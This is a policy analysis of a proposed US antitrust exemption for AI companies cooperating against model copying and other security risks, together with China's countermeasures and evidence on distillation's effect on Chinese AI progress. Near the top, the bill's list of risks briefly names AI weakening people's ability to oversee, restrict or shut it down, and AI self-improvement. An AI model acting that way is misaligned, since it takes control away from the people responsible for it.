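1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, could steal, distil, train or deploy AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI could substantially help someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
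3. AI could disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI could substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee it, restrict it or shut it down.
5. AI could improve itself, or help improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI could be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries or an entity under its control.

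*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. However, the bill covers much more than copying, because risks 2 to 5 need not involve China.

Risk 1 may not cover all Chinese copying, because it applies to entities that a government owns, controls or directs, and Moonshot is a private company. In September American security agencies said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying campaigns. Developers would have a better argument under risk 6, because the bill counts systematic querying to distil a model as unauthorised access. They could argue that the copying benefits China, or that an open-weight copy with strong hacking skills would help people build cyber weapons. The second argument is strong for a model like Mythos, but much weaker when the copied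 skill is answering customer complaints.

### What the companies could do

The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about one of these risks, as long as they act in good faith and only for a security purpose. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. A company that receives assistance must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses.

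This part of the new bill resembles the 2015 cybersecurity law. Under both, the protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The 2015 law also rules out exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive planning, but the new bill does not. The drafters may have had a good reason for this omission, since evidence of copying is evidence about customers. Still, it would make it easier for a developer to show a competitor more of its customer records than the investigation needs.

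The second protection covers agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their sole purpose is to reduce one of the six risks. The companies must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. Three developers could use this protection to offer their newest models only to trusted partners for 90 days. Just Security suggests that companies could also jointly give the government more than 30 days to test a model before release, so that none of them falls behind by allowing the extra time alone.

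The ban on boycotts applies only to the first protection. An agreement never to serve Moonshot could therefore qualify for the second protection because it limits the "use" of AI, and an agreement among cloud providers to stop hosting Kimi could qualify because it limits "deployment". A judge might read the bill more narrowly, but its text doesn't rule out this reading. This kind of agreement is also the most likely to harm businesses that have copied nothing.

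### Proving a security purpose

A company that claims the exemption must prove that, more likely than not, it acted in good faith and for an exclusive security purpose. "Exclusive" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. The exemption applies to both federal and state antitrust law, but private plaintiffs can still sue over anything it doesn't cover.

This test could cause trouble even for honest companies. Anthropic wants to stop dangerous copying, but it also wants to keep customers who might leave for a cheap copy. The bill's protection depends on the purpose of an action, so Anthropic could profit from the result and still be protected. But a plaintiff would search Anthropic's emails for signs that profit was the purpose, and one sales manager's message about the price of Claude could become the most important evidence in the case.

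The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop joint action that violates the antitrust laws. The companies would lose their protection if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their action would probably increase the overall risk, whatever their intentions. For example, developers might hold back a model that finds software flaws while attackers were already using an older one, which would leave hospitals and banks without a useful defence.

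The bill does not require the Justice Department to approve a delay and sets no waiting period, so the companies could send their notice on Monday and begin the delay on Tuesday. It also sets no maximum length for the delay. The notice would be confidential, so subscribers might never learn why three companies had all postponed their new models.

An earlier version had stronger checks in some respects. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, would have required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General and let either seek an injunction. Companies would have lost their immunity if either found that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill removes the FTC's role and that ground for intervention. It also protects agreements to delay, while the June version protected exchanges of information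 and assistance for coordinating a delay.

### Is it in the defence bill?

As of 4 December 2026, it was not publicly known whether the final annual defence bill would include an antitrust exemption for AI. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. In early December, Eastland reported that the final package could appear within days, with the three chip bills in it, but did not mention the exemption. Lau and colleagues did not mention it either in their list of provisions circulating in November.

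That is weak evidence that negotiators had dropped the bill, because both accounts were about chips. If the final text leaves the bill out and Congress does not pass it some other way, it will lapse in early January. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it in the new Congress, starting with support from both parties.

### The argument over a waiver

The exemption attracted far more attention after Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September. He called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Most of the critics' replies concern a slowdown, not the exchange of evidence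 about copiers.

Altman, Woodward and Kanter have all suggested that cooperation on safety does not need an antitrust exemption. Yet Just Security notes that OpenAI, Altman's own company, and other laboratories have suggested for years that antitrust concerns are an obstacle to it. The two positions are compatible if some of the work is plainly legal and some is not. Kanter goes further and argues that companies don't need to coordinate at all to sell safe products.

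The sponsors respond that the legal uncertainty itself does harm. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office argues that developers see copying attacks first but hesitate to work together, and that current law protects the sharing of cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI. Just Security, whose writers advised the sponsors, adds that even clear guidance from the agencies would not stop private or state lawsuits. In September, for example, subscribers sued four developers.

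Kanter is right about many safety problems, since Anthropic can test Claude for dangerous abilities without asking Google. He is less convincing on copying, because each provider may miss a campaign spread over several of them. The sponsors have the better argument on exchanging evidence. The bill would mostly confirm what the law probably already allows, and it would let security staff get on with their work.

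Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, argued that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI companies are not exempt from them. The bill's sponsors could agree with her, since it exempts companies only from antitrust law and a developer would still be liable for a defective model. But product law does not protect Google from antitrust claims when it warns Anthropic about a suspicious customer.

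A more serious objection is that an exemption would entrench the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has been the bluntest critic, and PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the concern. The sponsors reply, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, that their bill preserves existing protections against price fixing and monopolisation. Just Security adds that small developers could also use the exemption, and now have even fewer ways to cooperate than members of the Frontier Model Forum.

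These answers work well for information sharing but badly for delays, because the bill's explicit ban on price fixing and monopolisation does not cover delays. The sponsors could say that a delay meant to raise prices would fail the test of exclusive purpose, but the test would help only if somebody sued and a court reached that question. Small developers would be allowed to join an agreement, but the large ones would not have to invite them. A startup that builds its product on Claude could lose three months to a delay it had no part in, while a competitor that is a trusted partner used the new model.

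### Safeguards against a cartel

Section 708 involves government officials from the beginning, while the Schiff-Banks bill mostly leaves companies to justify their coordination afterwards.

| Safeguard | Section 708 | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before the companies act | Required | Not required: notice only, and only for delays |
| Search for a less restrictive option | The Attorney General must make a finding | None |
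| Officials at meetings | Required | Not required |
| Public notice | Required | None, and notices of delays are confidential |
| Time limit | Five years, renewable | None |
| Burden of proof | On the company | On the company |

The bill's light approach suits the exchange of evidence because that exchange has to be fast and does little harm to honest customers. The companies should still stay within the limits of the cement case by sharing only technical evidence and deciding separately whom to block. A customer who loses access because of a competitor's warning should also be able to find that out and appeal.

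A joint delay needs something closer to section 708. The Justice Department could have, for example, ten days to object before a delay begins, and the companies could be required to explain why sharing evidence would not be enough. The delay would end on a fixed date unless the department agreed to extend it. Officials, or at least someone other than the participating developers, would set the rules for choosing trusted partners, so that a developer could not use the delay to harm a competitor. The department would publish the notice after the delay ended, without sensitive technical details.

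Congress could also extend the bill's ban on boycotts and price fixing to delays. That would require changing a few words, and it would make the sponsors' assurance about existing protections true of the whole bill. If a government wants American companies to refuse a named Chinese developer altogether, it can use sanctions or the Entity List, which require officials to take responsibility for the decision.

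## How do China and other governments enlist companies, and how do they respond to Washington?

The Chinese government directs its AI companies more closely than the American government does, but mostly in what they buy, sell and own. It has rationed their purchases of Nvidia chips, cancelled the sale of one startup to Meta and proposed export licences for their best models. The public record does not show officials asking Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot to act together against OpenAI or Anthropic, so most of this is industrial policy and only loosely resembles coordinated pressure on a rival project. An export ban on models would resemble it more, because American companies such as Anysphere build products on Chinese models.

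### Published rules and private instructions

Beijing publishes some of its rules and gives other instructions in private. Officials can change the private instructions without announcing it, and outsiders learn of them only through press reports, often based on unnamed sources.

| Measure | How it became public | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and licences for exports of 23 AI technologies | Published draft | Proposed |
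| Registration before such exports | Published announcement | In force since 16 October |
| Decrees against foreign sanctions and similar measures | Published text | In force since April |
| Cancellation of Meta's purchase of Manus | Official statement | Carried out by August |
| Limits on buying Nvidia's H200 | Press reports | Nvidia no longer ships the chip |
| Approval for American investment in named AI companies | Press reports | Unconfirmed |
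| Travel limits on two Manus founders | Press reports | Unknown |

### Rationing Nvidia's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, then the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. After Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, Chinese companies still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, which left their orders unanswered for months.

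In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips if they said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total under discussion was up to 200,000, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026).

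By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each to buy. Beijing wanted them to keep most of the rest outside the mainland, to protect demand for Chinese chips. They could use H200s in Hong Kong, but Goel points out in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Hong Kong is short of data-centre space and electricity.

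The companies' interests diverge most clearly from the state's over the use of domestic chips. Chinese developers increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but most still train new ones on Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's. When a developer has to use Huawei's chips, Huawei gains revenue and experience, while the developer's own work is delayed.

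Huawei may not have had enough chips to sell anyway. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but was allocated 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, DeepSeek could not have trained that model on Huawei chips alone, even if it had wanted to, and a limited allocation of Nvidia chips was a sensible compromise.

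The ration now matters much less because Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to any country by November, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*.

### Meta and Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect developed the agent, then moved its headquarters to Singapore after an American venture capital firm invested. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

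In January, Chinese regulators started reviewing Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the AI startup Manus. In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the investment and told the parties to cancel it, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The deal had already closed, and Meta had put the technology into some of its own products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind, so the order was mostly a warning to others.

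By June Meta had acted on the order and cut its operational and data ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

Beijing claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because its engineers had built the product in China. According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale to Meta, and China treats technology developed there as a domestic asset. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

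According to a report cited in the same article, Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance now need government approval before they accept American investment. Founders of such companies may want foreign money or a foreign buyer for ordinary commercial reasons, but the state wants to keep the technology and can block either.

The travel limits on Manus's founders are also the clearest example of officials keeping AI staff in the country. China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving on national security grounds, though they don't always disclose when they do so. One case during a disputed sale is not enough to show that China generally bans AI researchers from going abroad.

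### Licences for the best models

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that Chinese companies are barred from exporting or need a licence to export. The notice, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also told exporters to register any transfer of these technologies from that day. Registration covers sales and licences of technology to foreigners, and any change that gives a foreign owner control of it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that this last category codifies the Manus case, because a similar sale in future would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad.

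By ChinaTalk's account, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

- **Training computation:** at least 10²⁶ operations. No Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
- **Size:** at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3.
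- **Rank:** a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure.

The third threshold is the broadest, since a fairly weak model could qualify by being popular. The draft would also ban some exports outright, including models trained on what China classifies as its "core data" and offered as services, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

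The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. The next large model may not be exempt, because its weights are secret until the developer publishes them. The ministry has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Even an automatic licence would give officials a chance to stop a release. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule is final.

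The proposal could hurt the companies it is meant to protect. Chinese developers won foreign users largely by giving their model weights away, and some now sell abroad too. Z.AI, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Under the draft, deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, though a provider using its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence.

The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the new controls as a proposal, although the registration duty already applied.

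### The duty to help the security services

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state security agencies. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when those agencies lawfully seek data, and may not hand data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval.

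These laws would matter if a security agency asked Moonshot for a foreign customer's records. They would also make it difficult for an American court to get the training logs that could show whether Moonshot copied Claude. But they do not create a general duty to follow industrial policy. They would not require a company to buy Huawei chips, for example, because that is not intelligence work. The NDRC can ration Nvidia's chips without an intelligence law because it approves each purchase.

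The intelligence law lets the Chinese state demand help from companies. American critics often cite it as proof that Chinese companies act for the state, but it doesn't show whether officials knew of the alleged copying or asked for it.

### Beijing's answer to the copying charge

On 9 September 2026, a day after three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that American companies' own reports show that they extensively distill Chinese models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the full statement.

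The first defence is that the charge is false, and the second is that the conduct is normal. The ministry did not discuss the fraudulent accounts. Its accusation of double standards would be stronger if American companies had used false names or broken a licence to train on Chinese models, but it did not claim that they had.

The ministry also complained that some American AI companies put "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms" in their user agreements. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is an obvious example. If Chinese authorities adopted that view in a legal case, they could treat the terms as the offence and the copying that violated them as a reasonable response.

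The ministry ended its statement by saying that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States but would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It did not specify the countermeasures. Five weeks later, the ministry proposed the new export controls, but it cited safety as the reason and never presented them as retaliation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was milder, crediting China's progress to self-reliance and calling for more cooperation, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

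Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that in November another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the new American rule on overseas data centres "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for a state applying its laws to conduct abroad. A Chinese decree has addressed the practice since April.

### China's laws against foreign sanctions

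China has been building legal defences against foreign sanctions since 2020. That year it created an Unreliable Entity List, whose targets include foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese ones and cause them serious harm. In January 2021 the Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules that let it forbid compliance with certain foreign laws. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which followed that June, provides the legal basis for countermeasures against foreign organisations and people that take part in sanctions on China, according to Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*.

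Two decrees in April 2026 combined these tools. Decree 834, of 7 April, protects supply chains, and Decree 835, of 13 April, addresses overreaching foreign laws. According to Conventus Law, the earlier blocking rules mostly concerned American attempts to stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. Decree 835 covers any foreign measure that officials find improper and harmful to China, so it could apply to AI sanctions.

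Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* sets out how Decree 835 works:

1. The State Council's legal department, with other agencies, decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, the foreign state's connection with the conduct, the harm to China and any other factor it finds relevant.
2. Once it identifies a measure, no organisation or individual may carry the measure out or help to do so.
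3. Officials can put foreign companies that promote the measure or take part in it on a Malicious Entity List. They can then freeze those companies' assets in China, bar their staff from entry, and restrict their trade, investment and access to data.
4. Officials can also order a particular company not to comply with the foreign measure. If it disobeys, they can fine it, restrict its trade or stop its staff from leaving China.
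5. A Chinese company that suffers losses can sue whoever carried out the measure.

China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, under the older rules. The order barred Chinese citizens and organisations from recognising or complying with American sanctions on five oil refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. It did not concern AI, but it shows that Beijing is now willing to use a power it had left unused for five years.

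### A company under two orders

Suppose Washington imposes blocking sanctions on Moonshot, a step it had only threatened as of late 2026. A Singapore cloud company rents computing power to Moonshot and has a subsidiary in Shanghai. It earns $40 million a year from Moonshot, $200 million from other Chinese customers and $900 million from the rest of the world. All its data centres use American chips.

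Dropping Moonshot would lose the company $40 million and put another $200 million at risk in China, but keeping it would risk the company's supply of American chips and therefore all its revenue. The company will almost certainly obey Washington, whatever Chinese law requires. Its lawyers would try to reduce the damage by asking Washington for a licence to wind the contract down slowly, or Beijing for an exemption, which the 2021 blocking rules allow.

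The Shanghai subsidiary is in the worst position. An order like the one issued in May would bind it directly, because it is a Chinese company even though its parent is not. Its managers live in China and could face travel limits or fines for a decision someone in Singapore made.

Blaming the cancellation on something else, such as a late payment, could be risky for the company. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions may itself bring a Chinese investigation, so the real reason would matter. The same problem has arisen under the European Union's blocking statute, which forbids compliance with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may generally end a contract without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggests it did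 so to comply with the sanctions, the company must prove otherwise.

If the data centres ran on Huawei chips, the company would have much less to lose by defying Washington. China's effort to replace Nvidia would therefore also make its blocking laws more effective, although Huawei would first have to make enough chips for foreign customers.

If Washington requested rather than ordered the company to refuse to serve Moonshot, the company could not cite a legal duty in its defence, and the refusal would look like its own choice. China designed the Unreliable Entity List partly for such refusals, and Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) warns that the April decrees may also reach "discriminatory de-risking", meaning a company's decision to reduce its dealings with China. Chinese officials could more easily portray a joint refusal by several companies as discrimination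 than one company's decision about one customer.

China has little hold over Anthropic, which does not sell Claude there. Nvidia is more exposed, since China still accounted for roughly 10 percent of its shipments in November, in products such as gaming and car chips. Apple has a similar problem with memory chips. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apple has been testing Chinese memory chips during a worldwide shortage, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the administration doesn't want it to buy them.

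Smaller companies in third countries can come under pressure without any government order. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers in November that they must earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider with $60 million of Chinese revenue and $40 million from elsewhere would have to give up about $22 million of its Chinese revenue or add about as much elsewhere. It could not easily complain to Washington, because the demand came from its supplier.

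Obeying the Chinese government can also put a company in conflict with American law. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, the companies replied that their government had required it, and the Commerce Ministry supported them in court. A jury awarded the buyers about $147 million in 2013. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it as conclusive. An appeals court still ordered the case dismissed in 2021, because Chinese law had made it impossible for the companies to obey both countries. A Chinese developer that joined a state-directed boycott of American companies could try the same defence, but it would need to show that Chinese law required it to take part, and a private hint from an official probably wouldn't be enough.

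### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to enlist other governments as well as companies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. By August 2026 the coalition had 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* places no duty on any company. Its signatories say they believe in "mobilizing" private industry and want to combine the strengths of "strategic companies and firms" from their economies. They also support a "trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and promise to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. A chipmaker in South Korea or Japan would have to stop selling to a Chinese customer only if its own government required it by law.

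At a summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a still looser statement on AI opportunity. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, joined Pax Silica that month and then joined China's competing framework, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At a meeting in Shanghai in July, 29 countries agreed to set up the organization.

American officials then drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of conflicting initiatives. The draft reads in part, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft was undated and did not mention China, and that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked" documents.

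The draft therefore shows that officials considered threatening governments. A country could leave China's framework in response without changing anything its companies do. The threat is also weak, because membership so far brings mostly meetings and the prospect of joint investment, and because Washington would lose a source of minerals if Kazakhstan chose China. The only Chinese response on record from that week appeared in the state press, where a trade scholar told Qi and Yin that the United States was drawing a "digital curtain" through the world market.

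### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor". The technologies include software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give them a military, intelligence or economic advantage.

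That definition could cover a model's weights, and perhaps the answers that a copier collects from it. But the declaration does not direct any company to protect them, share evidence or refuse a customer. Any such duty would have to come later, from each government's own law. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, and the five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. The last would be a natural place to discuss model copying.

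Israel welcomed the declaration. Erez Askal, who heads its national AI directorate, said technological sovereignty comes from "deep alliances", not isolation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Singapore may have had mixed feelings, because being a trusted partner did not exempt it from the extra licence requirement in the American data-centre rule released the same day.

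Mao Ning replied for Beijing the next day, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). She did not announce any measure against the signatories.

### Europe's answer

Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported that in early December the Dutch and French governments strongly opposed the MATCH Act, the American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales to China. The two positions are compatible because the Netherlands loses nothing by signing a declaration about shared security, while the bill could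 reduce the revenue of its most important technology company.

France and the Netherlands were also bringing companies together for their own purposes. On 3 December President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that ASML, Airbus, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens would cooperate on AI projects. ASML and Mistral, a French model developer, plan to build computing capacity in Europe, and several of the others plan large chip design centres. The companies asked for lighter regulation but not for subsidies.

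The announced projects don't require the eight companies to refuse business from anyone, so they don't amount to coordinated pressure. The governments were trying to make Europe less dependent on the United States and China. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris meeting that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

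## Does coordinated pressure slow the rival, and what does it cost?

Nobody has measured whether joint action by AI companies slows a rival, partly because there has been little of it. The indirect evidence consists of estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones, experiments on what distillation can do, and figures on Chinese chips and models. It suggests that copying speeds up developers who would make progress anyway, so stopping it would probably delay them by months rather than years.

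### How large is the American lead?

According to Just Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The same article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared only cyber abilities and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6–10 months in 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026.

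Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, using ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. President Trump made the largest claim, telling reporters in September that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

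| Who | American or closed-model lead | Date | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | January 2026 | American and Chinese models on a combined index |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2.7 percent | March 2026 | The best American and Chinese models in users' votes |
| Meserole | 4 to 6 months | June 2026 | American and foreign models, by an unstated method |
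| AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Mid-2026 | Closed and open-weight models on cyber abilities |
| Chhabra of Anthropic | 6 to 9 months | July 2026 | An average across American and Chinese models |
| Trump | At least 12 months | September 2026 | Unstated |

Most of the figures in months are around six or seven, but averaging them would be a mistake. The British institute's figures, for example, count American open-weight models among the followers but not closed Chinese models, so they don't compare countries.

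Stanford's percentage can't be converted into months. The voting site turns votes into chess-style ratings. If the best American model were rated 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,460, the gap would be 2.7 percent, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anyone's preferences.

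Leads measured in months have a different problem, because they depend on how fast the leader is improving. If a rival scores 10 points below a frontier that rises by 20 points a year, it is six months behind. If both speed up to 40 points a year, the gap is still 10 points, but the rival is now only three months behind. Limited releases add more ambiguity, because the lead can be counted from when a few partners get a model or from when everyone does.

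Meserole's 12 to 18 months is the lead that American models used to have, while the nearly identical figure from Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra is the lead they would have had in July without distillation. Anyone can check Meserole's figure against old models, but Chhabra's requires an estimate of how fast Chinese developers would have moved without copying, and he did not publish one. Both men represent companies that want action against copying. Epoch and the British institute have less at stake, but neither of their figures isolates the effect of distillation.

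### What copying contributes

Fedasiuk argues that distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he considers Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents home-grown. He concludes that stopping distillation attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

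An experiment from early 2025 shows how distillation can speed up a developer. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a mid-sized Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer.

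A rival could easily hide 1,000 exchanges from a defence based on spotting large volumes of requests. But Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics. The examples mostly trained it to apply that knowledge by reasoning at length, and a weaker starting model would probably have gained much less.

DeepSeek ran a more direct comparison for its R1 paper. It trained one version of a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone and another on answers from R1. The first got 47 percent on the same competition, and the second got about 73 percent. Distillation can therefore be cheaper and better than working out the skill independently, if the developer has a good teacher model. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the frontier would still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer that only copies can therefore get close to the leader but will struggle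 to overtake it.

Both experiments used small models and questions with definite answers, so they don't show how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered some evidence about finished models in July, when he said officials were "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He may have meant deliberate statistical marks or just characteristic phrases. Phrases are weak evidence because the web is full of text that American models wrote, and any developer that trains on the web will pick some of it up. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation when R1 went through peer review in 2025, and denied having deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers. Even a deliberate watermark would show only that a developer had used the answers, not how much they had helped.

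Chips seem to be a tighter constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. This is fairly good evidence that the ban hurts, since he had little reason to flatter American policy. His engineers got around part of the problem by training V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules, and rewriting much of the training software to cope with the chips' slower connections.

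Copying, research and chips each affect the value of the others, so Chinese progress can't be neatly divided into a percentage from each. Copied answers are useless without chips to train on and engineers who can choose the good ones. A developer short of chips has more reason to copy, because it is less able to generate and test its own training data. Chip controls may therefore have encouraged some of the copying that American companies now complain about. If so, restricting both chips and copying would slow Chinese developers more than restricting either alone.

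### How to test joint action

A fair test would need a known starting date and a comparison. Suppose American providers begin pooling evidence in January, when Chinese models trail by five months both on coding, which copiers seek most, and on another ability they rarely ask about. A year later, the gap is eight months on coding and six on the other ability. The coding gap has grown by three months and the other by one, so pooling may have caused a two-month delay in coding.

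The estimate would fail if something else had affected coding in particular, such as an American breakthrough. The testers would also need secret questions that no developer had trained on, and results from more than one or two Chinese companies. They would need the providers to estimate how many useful answers still got through. Anthropic says it is closing millions of accounts a week, but that doesn't show how many answers got through, because a reseller can replace a closed account.

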